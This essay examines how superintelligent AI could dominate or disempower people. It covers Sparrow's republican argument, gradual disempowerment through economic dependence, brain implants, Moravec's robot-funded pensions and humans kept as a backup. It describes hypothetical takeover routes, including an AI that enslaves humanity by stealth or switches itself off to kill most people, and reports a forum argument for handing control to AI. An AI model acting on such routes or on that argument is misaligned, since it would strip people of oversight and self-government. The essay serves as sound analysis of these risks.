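Some designers hope for a system that finds out what people want and then does it, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but a system can ask people what they want without having to comply. Suppose a town votes to keep an old bridge that the system would otherwise demolish. If the bridge is still there 50 years later, it is only because the system let it stand. If the system must follow only people's *considered* wishes, somebody also has to decide which wishes count, and a system that can dismiss a vote as hasty has much of the power that worries Sparrow.

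A system that could never want to act against people is a harder case for him. He accepts that it strains republican intuitions, and that people would remain free if its design made betrayal truly impossible. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a mind with such fixed desires would still count as an agent. Its idea of people's interests would also be fixed, so a machine built in 1900 to serve those interests as its engineers understood them might still be defending their empires.

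Sparrow's standard may also be too strict for human societies. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued against Pettit in 2017 that a large enough group of fellow citizens could always overpower any individual. Everyone's freedom would then depend on what other people were willing to do, and nobody would be free in Pettit's sense. But a hostile majority has to form, agree on a plan and find police officers and soldiers to carry it out, any of whom may refuse. A superintelligence with its own machines would need nobody's cooperation, which is a very large difference, though only one of degree.

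Republican theorists normally deal with domination by reforming institutions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of an independent central bank, which works partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. Legislators could restrict the powers of a bank that dominated the public or replace its officials, but such reforms would not address the cause if the domination came from a gap in capability. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use to people who could not exercise it in practice, and Pettit's theory does not explain what it would mean for them to contest a decision.

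This is convincing if the machine resists. If it doesn't, people can still refuse it even though they are less capable, as officials do when they ban driverless taxis, but only if they can manage without it. In Minsky's example, a country that cannot feed itself without the machine can no longer refuse it, however obedient the machine is.

Others would accept dependence for the sake of welfare. If a friendly superintelligence had cured their child of leukaemia, parents might find talk of domination rather fussy. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to an AI with the right aims. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet, but he wants them to recognise what they would be giving up.

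Part of this disagreement is about risk. If the machine's goodwill had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of a failure within 50 years would be about 40 per cent, and people would have no remedy. Anyone who cares about welfare has reason to fear that. But Sparrow would object even if there were no risk, and that part of the disagreement is about what each side values. His case is strongest if people could get most of the same benefits from narrower systems that they could switch off without serious loss.

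### What ubiquity adds

Pettit's third condition concerns particular choices, so domination can cover many of a person's choices or only a few. A landlord can make a tenant's home life miserable but has no say over which train the tenant catches. If one system runs a city's sensors, doors, payments and transport, whoever controls it can interfere with most of what a person does in a day.

If a woman wants to attend a protest against the system's operator, the operator can decline her fare, keep the station gate shut and track her if she walks instead. Separate suppliers would protect her because their errors and grudges rarely coincide. If four companies ran these services, and each had an independent one in a hundred chance of refusing her on a given day, all four would refuse her on one day in 100 million. A single system with the same chance of refusing her would deny her all four services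 on one day in a hundred.

Leaving also becomes harder. Unlike a customer who switches bakeries, someone who leaves a citywide system may lose access to their home, their wages and the bus at once. Other people's choices make leaving harder still, since shops stop taking cash once few customers use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect something similar in culture. As more of social life runs through AI, parts of it may become as hard to navigate without AI as a court is without a lawyer.

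None of this requires much intelligence. A list of names and an instruction not to open the gate would be enough to keep the woman at home. Intelligence matters in Sparrow's argument because it would let a machine acquire the capacity to interfere, but a ubiquitous network already provides that capacity. If the network only follows orders, its operator is the master. A servant could stop anticipating the master's wishes when the household was out, but sensors make that harder.

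The two sources of power call for different remedies. Cash, metal keys and competing bus companies would give people considerable protection from an operator of ordinary intelligence, but much less from a superintelligence that could outwit the bus companies.

### When institutions no longer need people

People can also become dependents because nobody needs their work. Good had expected robots to leave too few jobs. Vinge wrote in 1993 that automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work, fulfilling old predictions of "true technological unemployment". He also repeated Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

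Kulveit and colleagues develop a similar idea more fully. They argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, but mainly because these institutions can't run without people. Dean Ball makes the same point about governments. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Most firms therefore have to hire people and sell things, directly or indirectly, to people.

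| What people supply | Who needs it | The influence it gives them | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Firms | They can strike or resign | AI labour |
| Spending | Firms | They can buy something else | Purchases by AI-run businesses |
| Taxes | Governments | They can demand a say in return | Taxes on AI profits |
| Policing and military service | Governments | They can refuse orders | Automated surveillance and weapons |

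If AI takes over the functions in the last column, people lose the influence those functions gave them. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Competition discourages human oversight, as Vinge expected, and employers must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for a human but not for an AI. Expectations speed up the change, because a student who thinks that AI will soon do a translator's work won't spend four years learning to do it, which leaves fewer human translators to choose from.

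Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People might not see this coming because, in the paper's model, wages rise for some time as AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete.

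The state could tax AI to pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer relied on taxing their earnings. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other rents and can ignore much of their population. By contrast, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and the schooling they provided helped bring democracy roughly two generations later.

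*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free health care, schooling and many public jobs. These two countries support the argument better than poor ones would, because their citizens, like wards, are fairly comfortable but have very little power to replace those in charge. A token tax could fund similar comfort, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI for revenue.

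Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large inflow of rents, at least in a country that still needs its own people as teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that scenarios like this one leave out most of politics. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may organise, and voters may turn against the technology, even before it can replace anyone, just as a rumour can cause a run on a solvent bank. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity",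 because the expectation of a technological singularity would cause it.

History supports his point about conflict, but conflict doesn't guarantee that people win. A strike hurts a firm only while the firm needs the strikers, so timing matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, arguing that companies that gain from AI will use their money to influence both public opinion and the law, so the institutions people would use to resist will come under pressure at the same time.

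*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners show that the vote can be enough to protect people without work. Most of them no longer have jobs, but politicians fear losing their votes. However, the officials who pay pensions also have a personal interest in the system, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether a vote would protect people as well if machines ran the pension office and guarded the parliament.

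Other critics suggest that people could live on shares in the companies that own the AI. This would keep them fed if they held shares before their labour lost its value and a government still enforced their property rights. Some also think that a few people are more likely than AIs to end up with power. That would not help everyone else, because a small group with machines to work and fight for it would need their consent no more than AIs would.

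*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could respond to these problems as they emerge. They could if the warning signs came early. Rising wages would be a very misleading sign, so Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately, and also the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Jobs, wages and bargaining power

The early evidence on employment was mixed. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

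Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark. In 2023 and 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their time on average, but they could rule out an effect on earnings or hours of more than about 1 per cent.

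The two results are compatible, because Danish firms could have left existing staff alone while American firms hired fewer beginners, and the American data run later. It is also less clear that AI caused the Stanford result, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose, although the pattern remained when the economists excluded those companies. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how those agents will affect employment. If firms are hiring fewer beginners, they will later be short of experienced staff and have another reason to automate, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

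However, employment and pay don't measure bargaining power very well. If output per worker rises from 100 to 150 while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the average wage rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it covers, so technology that reduced the share would raise pay. The estimate relies on a general model of competitive markets, and wages would fall if firms took the larger share through market power. Even when wages rise, as in the example, owners' income rises faster, from 40 to 75 per worker. Workers can afford more than before but have less say in what the economy produces.

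### How people treat animals

Vinge thought that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He suggested imagining the alternatives by considering the different ways people treat animals. People take dogs to the vet, breed pigs for slaughter, test drugs on mice and poison rats. This treatment depends much more on what people want from each species than on its intelligence, since pigs seem to be about as clever as dogs.

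He expected a posthuman world to have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, inside devices or as components of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

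Horses are the nearest parallel to people without work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Many of those that remain live very well. Unlike horses, people can still vote on the technology that might replace them and buy shares in the companies that make it.

Kulveit and colleagues prefer to compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. This comparison also exposes a gap in their argument, because being needed protects people only if they are able to refuse. Farmers need their cattle, but this gives the cattle no say. Slave owners needed the labour of the people they owned, and used force to stop them withholding it.

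Wards may have somebody to speak for them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue their case, while other humans care only about their own growth and security. People might likewise have loyal AI advocates. But an honest advocate can still lose the argument, and the monkeys would then lose the forest unless a court could stop the developers. Only some of the monkeys have representatives, and people's access would also be uneven if the best advocates went to whoever could pay for them.

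## Humans as merged, as ancestors, as a reserve or as parts of a larger system

Describing humans as owners, pets or wards treats them as separate from the machines. Some writers expect the boundary between the two to shift or to stop mattering.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expects that nobody will be able to tell people from machines. In 2005 he wrote that the world "will still be human" after the singularity, and that the unmistakably human quality is our drive to extend our physical and mental reach. By that definition, a machine that kept extending its reach would count as human, while a person content with their limits might not. Civilisation would stay human in this sense as long as it kept expanding, which is little reassurance to people who wonder whether they will have a place in it.

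In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil forecast that neural implants would improve people's senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s. At the end of 2026, no company sells an implant that improves a healthy person's memory or thinking. The implants that work best restore functions lost to illness or injury.

Vinge's intelligence amplification doesn't need surgery, because he counted every improvement in finding and sharing information as a small gain in intelligence. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because humans have already evolved the abilities that are hardest to build.

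Merging with machines might leave people in command. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, paraphrases the novelist David Brin's idea that computers could act as a new outer layer of the brain. They would supply processing power, while the organic part would supply desires and goals.

Chess suggests that this division of labour may not last. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer help in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes the move worse, which leaves the human contributing only the aim of winning. Outside chess, people also have to choose between aims, but they do so partly by judging where each would lead, and an amplified person would rely on the computer for that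 judgement too.

Vinge had hoped amplification would be a clearly safer path, but was disappointed. He feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. In 2010 he still thought sudden, extreme amplification would be dangerous, but that amplification might happen gradually.

Gradual change would give everyone else time to pass laws or buy the same equipment, but it might not close the gap. If each year's enhancements double a person's ability, someone who starts three years late stays at an eighth of the leaders' level unless the leaders slow down, however cheap the equipment becomes.

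### How fast the implants are

In 1993 Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.)

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a paralysed man who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. The implant decoded his attempted speech at an average of 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), a participant typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the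 record for a speech implant as 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, and puts natural conversation at about 160 words a minute.

Other developers report communication speed directly in bits per second. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), several of Neuralink's 21 participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second, but Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024* describes this as a preclinical result, so no person has yet communicated at that speed.

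We can compare these figures by converting words to bits, using Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per letter, with five letters to a word. The rows are only roughly comparable, because moving a cursor to a target is a different task from speaking.

| Link | Reported speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 words a minute | about 2 |
| Speech implant at home | 56 words a minute | about 5 |
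| Neuralink's cursor | – | over 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Vinge's link for stroke patients | – | 100 |
| Paradromics' preclinical test | – | over 200 |
| Vinge's link to the optic nerve | – | about 1,000,000 |

Vinge asked for a higher data rate than patients need. Ordinary conversation carries far less than 100 bits a second, and the man with the speech implant worked and talked to his family at about a twentieth of that rate.

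Vinge's optic nerve link would send information into the brain, whereas these implants read it out. More input might not help much either. A human retina already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, by the estimate in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). Yet *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister which found that people choose their actions at only about 10 bits a second in tasks from typing to memory. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this limit applies to deliberate thought, and that the unconscious control of movement carries much more. An implant might therefore make someone much better at a physical skill such as juggling without helping them make deliberate decisions any faster.

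A person can command a great deal at 10 bits a second, since a veto takes only one bit. But someone or something must first reduce millions of bits to a yes-or-no question. If the machine does this, it has a large influence on the answer.

The speech implant shows how refusal can work when part of the system is inside someone's head. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that the user, Casey Harrell, rated 79 per cent of his sentences as correct or mostly correct and could correct another 13 per cent. He was able to do this because the words appeared on a screen, where he could compare them with what he had meant. An implant that improved thinking directly might not allow this comparison, and its errors could feel like the user's own ideas.

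Harrell also depended on other people. Researchers came to his home two to four times a week for the first 280 days, and after that his caregivers set up the system. Implant users depend on manufacturers too. When the American company Second Sight ran out of money in 2020, more than 350 blind people had retinal implants that it no longer supported. They could refuse the company's terms only by giving up whatever sight the implants gave them. A merged person would depend on a manufacturer in the same way for memory and thought, and would need rights to repairs and to a second supplier more than the manufacturer's goodwill.

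### Whether an enlarged mind is the same person

Vinge also doubted that a person could live forever and remain the same person. He thought a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, seem more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". To go on living, a mind would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it was large enough, with the soul it started as.

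If a mind doubles in size 20 times, it becomes about a million times larger. Each doubling might feel like learning a language or growing up, and after each one the person could sincerely say that they were still themselves. But the original mind would end up as about a millionth of the whole. All its memories could remain and still have as little influence on what the whole mind wanted as a toddler's favourite colour has on an adult's choice of career.

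Kurzweil raises the same difficulty when he asks how a brain "enhanced a millionfold by neural implants" would differ from a machine copied from a brain and then expanded. If there is no difference, merging people with machines would produce much the same superhuman minds as building machines would. The starting point could still matter, because a mind that grew out of a person might keep some human loyalties, as Vinge hoped. But this influence would not satisfy people who hope to live on in such a mind.

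By that stage it would be very hard to go back. Someone who removed the implants would lose all but a millionth of their mind, a loss comparable to a catastrophic brain injury. Refusing would be easier near the beginning, but that is when the person knows least about what they are agreeing to.

The problem is clearer when a mind is copied. Kurzweil imagines a scan of himself waking up in a machine, remembering his childhood in Queens, and announcing that the technology works, while "old Ray" is still sitting in the scanner. The copy may have every right to call itself Ray Kurzweil, but the man in the scanner will still grow old and die.

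### Ancestors on a pension

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent robots "mind children". In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that they could count as humanity's "worthy successor" or as humanity itself in a new form, depending on one's point of view. He also worked out what humans would live on.

Moravec expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while people earned a living by entertaining one another. But he recognized that people would pay the robot industries for food and never get the money back, because robots would not pay for human entertainment. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still receive dividends, but he thought the majority would vote against living under hereditary owners. Governments could instead tax the robot companies to fund what he called the "long, comfortable retirement of the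 entire original-model human race", paying everyone a pension and lowering the retirement age until it approached birth.

In this scheme the pensioners are in charge. Robots can't vote, and people write the law directly into the companies' software so that the companies don't want to cheat. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage if engineers built them to enjoy it. People can outgrow human limits and become what he called "Exes", but they must give up their vote, their pension, their legal standing as humans and the right to live on Earth.

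Moravec's real-life models were Switzerland and the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work he expects robots to do. But he relies on voting to keep the pensions coming, and citizens of the Gulf states can hardly vote anyone out. He calls the vote one of the few advantages people would still have. Yet he also expects the companies to understand human minds so well that they can steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". They could steer voters the same way, unless the law in their software forbids it and the software works as intended.

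The Exes are a further danger. Moravec sends them into space because freely growing superintelligence is too dangerous for Earth, and he expects the economy there to grow faster than Earth's tame, heavily taxed one. If the Exes' economy grew by 10 per cent a year and Earth's by 5 per cent, the ratio of the Exes' economy to Earth's would increase more than a hundredfold in a century. Moravec suggests that the robot companies could provide a planetary defence, but the Exes would eventually be far stronger, and the pensioners' security would then depend on the Exes' decency. He gives some reason to expect decency, since trustworthy beings find more partners for joint ventures, but people on Earth might have nothing to offer as partners.

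A more basic objection is that people do not benefit from the success of whatever replaces them. If a developer evicts a village and moves in happier families, total happiness in the village may rise, but the old residents have still lost their homes, even if someone calls the newcomers their children.

Human generations also give way to strangers, but that is an imperfect precedent for giving way to machines. A farmer from 1700 would find our lives bewildering and perhaps wicked, and few people think humanity should therefore have stopped having children. But the farmer's generation died of old age and illness, not because its children pushed it out, and parents usually want children, know them and can hope for their help. Becoming ancestors is much easier to accept if nobody loses any years of life by it, and Moravec's pensions would meet that condition for as long as somebody paid them.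 The benefit to pensioners would come from the tax, though, so they would be just as well off if nobody regarded the robots as heirs.

### Humans as a backup

In his 2010 notes, Vinge gave superhuman machines a selfish reason to keep ordinary people. Existential disasters can happen to any being, he wrote, and "Humans are the all-purpose backup". Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. Some disasters could destroy even superhuman machines.
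2. Natural humans would survive some of those disasters.
3. The survivors could rebuild a technological civilisation, whatever had gone wrong.
4. The machines care what happens after their own destruction.
5. No cheaper backup would do as well.

The first two are plausible. An electromagnetic pulse that ruined chips everywhere would not directly hurt people, and a plague that killed people would not hurt chips. The fourth is less certain, because people would rebuild computing from scratch and end up with different machines, whereas a backup file restores the same document. A machine that cared only about its own survival would gain nothing from this. The fifth depends on imagination. Machines could bury spare computers deep underground or on the Moon, but a spare of the same design might share an unforeseen fault, so humans would be useful because they are so different.

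Vinge's stronger argument was that higher forms of life cannot survive without much of the rest of life, and that machines may have incurable deficiencies compared with living things. If so, they would need biology all the time. But they might not need humans, since the same reasoning might protect other organisms, such as soil bacteria, first.

Conservation biologists often use a rule of thumb that a population needs about 500 breeding members to keep its genetic variety in the long run, though some now prefer 1,000. Since not everyone has children, a human reserve would need a few thousand people. If cautious machines kept ten separate settlements of 10,000, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out in the disaster, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. There would be almost no reason to add an eleventh. At 2 per cent growth a year, 100,000 survivors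 would become 8 billion in about 570 years, and the delay would not matter to the machines because none would be left. The argument therefore justifies keeping about one person in 80,000 of those alive today.

The condition of people kept as a backup would matter as much as their number. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines a superintelligence that wants to get rid of people. It waits a century while they hand over every vital service, then switches itself off. Stock, who doesn't expect this to happen, estimates that 95 per cent of people would be dead within months, because they would have no seeds, no tools and no idea how to farm. A solar storm that destroyed the machines would have the same effect on such people. People kept as pampered pets would therefore be useless as a backup, and so would people who had merged with their computers.

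The reserve would need people who could grow food, deliver babies and set bones without help. They could use modern medicine as long as they could manage without it. The machines would also care what these people taught their children, because a community that hated computers might survive but never build one.

These people would not be in command, and the machines would depend on them only in a disaster that might never come. They could refuse to have children or to learn the old skills, which gives them more bargaining power than a pet has, but the machines could replace one settlement with another. Their position rests on the machines' self-interest, which is more reliable than goodwill because a machine that cared nothing for people would keep a backup as readily as a kind one. But this protection lasts only until the machines find a better backup, and it covers the population rather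 than any particular person.

### Parts of one organism

Stock also mentions that AI might keep people as "insurance" for a crisis, but he thinks they already have a larger role. He imagines a middling AI planning to enslave humanity by stealth, and points out that people are already doing everything the plan would require: building power stations and chip factories, mining rare earths, putting monitors everywhere and carrying their phones at all times.

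Gregory Stock doesn't regard it as a defeat, because he thinks people and machines belong to a single planetary organism, which he has called "Metaman" since 1993. In *A conversation with Gregory Stock*, Prisco reports that Stock considers Metaman a real biological entity and more than a metaphor. Mindplex's *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), a review of Stock's latest book, finds him ambiguous about whether Metaman has a will of its own.

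The claim that people serve AI does not show that AI controls them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued in a similar way that wheat domesticated humans, who cleared its fields, carried its water and spread it around the world, but wheat did not direct that work. Engineers who build data centres are serving employers and investors, and usually their own careers. If those people lost interest, construction would stop, even if more data centres would benefit the AI.

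To support the stronger claim, Stock would need evidence that ordinary dependence on technology cannot explain. A town depends on its waterworks, but that doesn't make the two a single organism. An organism keeps its internal conditions steady, repairs itself, and restrains parts that grow at the expense of the whole. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, other ships went round Africa, somewhat as blood flows around a clot, but each shipping company had its own reason to reroute. Better evidence would be the whole system regularly repairing damage that no company, government or individual had any interest in repairing.

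Global warming is evidence against Stock's idea that people and their machines form a single organism, Metaman. Mammals keep their temperature within narrow limits, while people and their machines have been heating the planet for more than a century, although most governments agree that this is harmful. Stock could answer that the organism is ill or still an infant, but if every failure can be explained that way, no observation could count against the idea. Natural selection also made ant colonies work as units by favoring those that outbred their rivals. Metaman has had no rivals, so selection cannot have shaped it in the same way.

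Being part of a larger organism gives people less security than it might seem to. Nobody in particular commands Metaman, and an individual can leave only by giving up most of modern life. According to the Mindplex review, Stock thinks the risk of catastrophe will be lower because AI depends on people to build and maintain its infrastructure. But in his switch-off story, people spend the century training robots to do everything humans do, which would end that dependence. He also expects that people who stay biological could eventually fade away. An organism can stay healthy while discarding its parts, as a human body does when it replaces roughly 330 billion of its cells every day.
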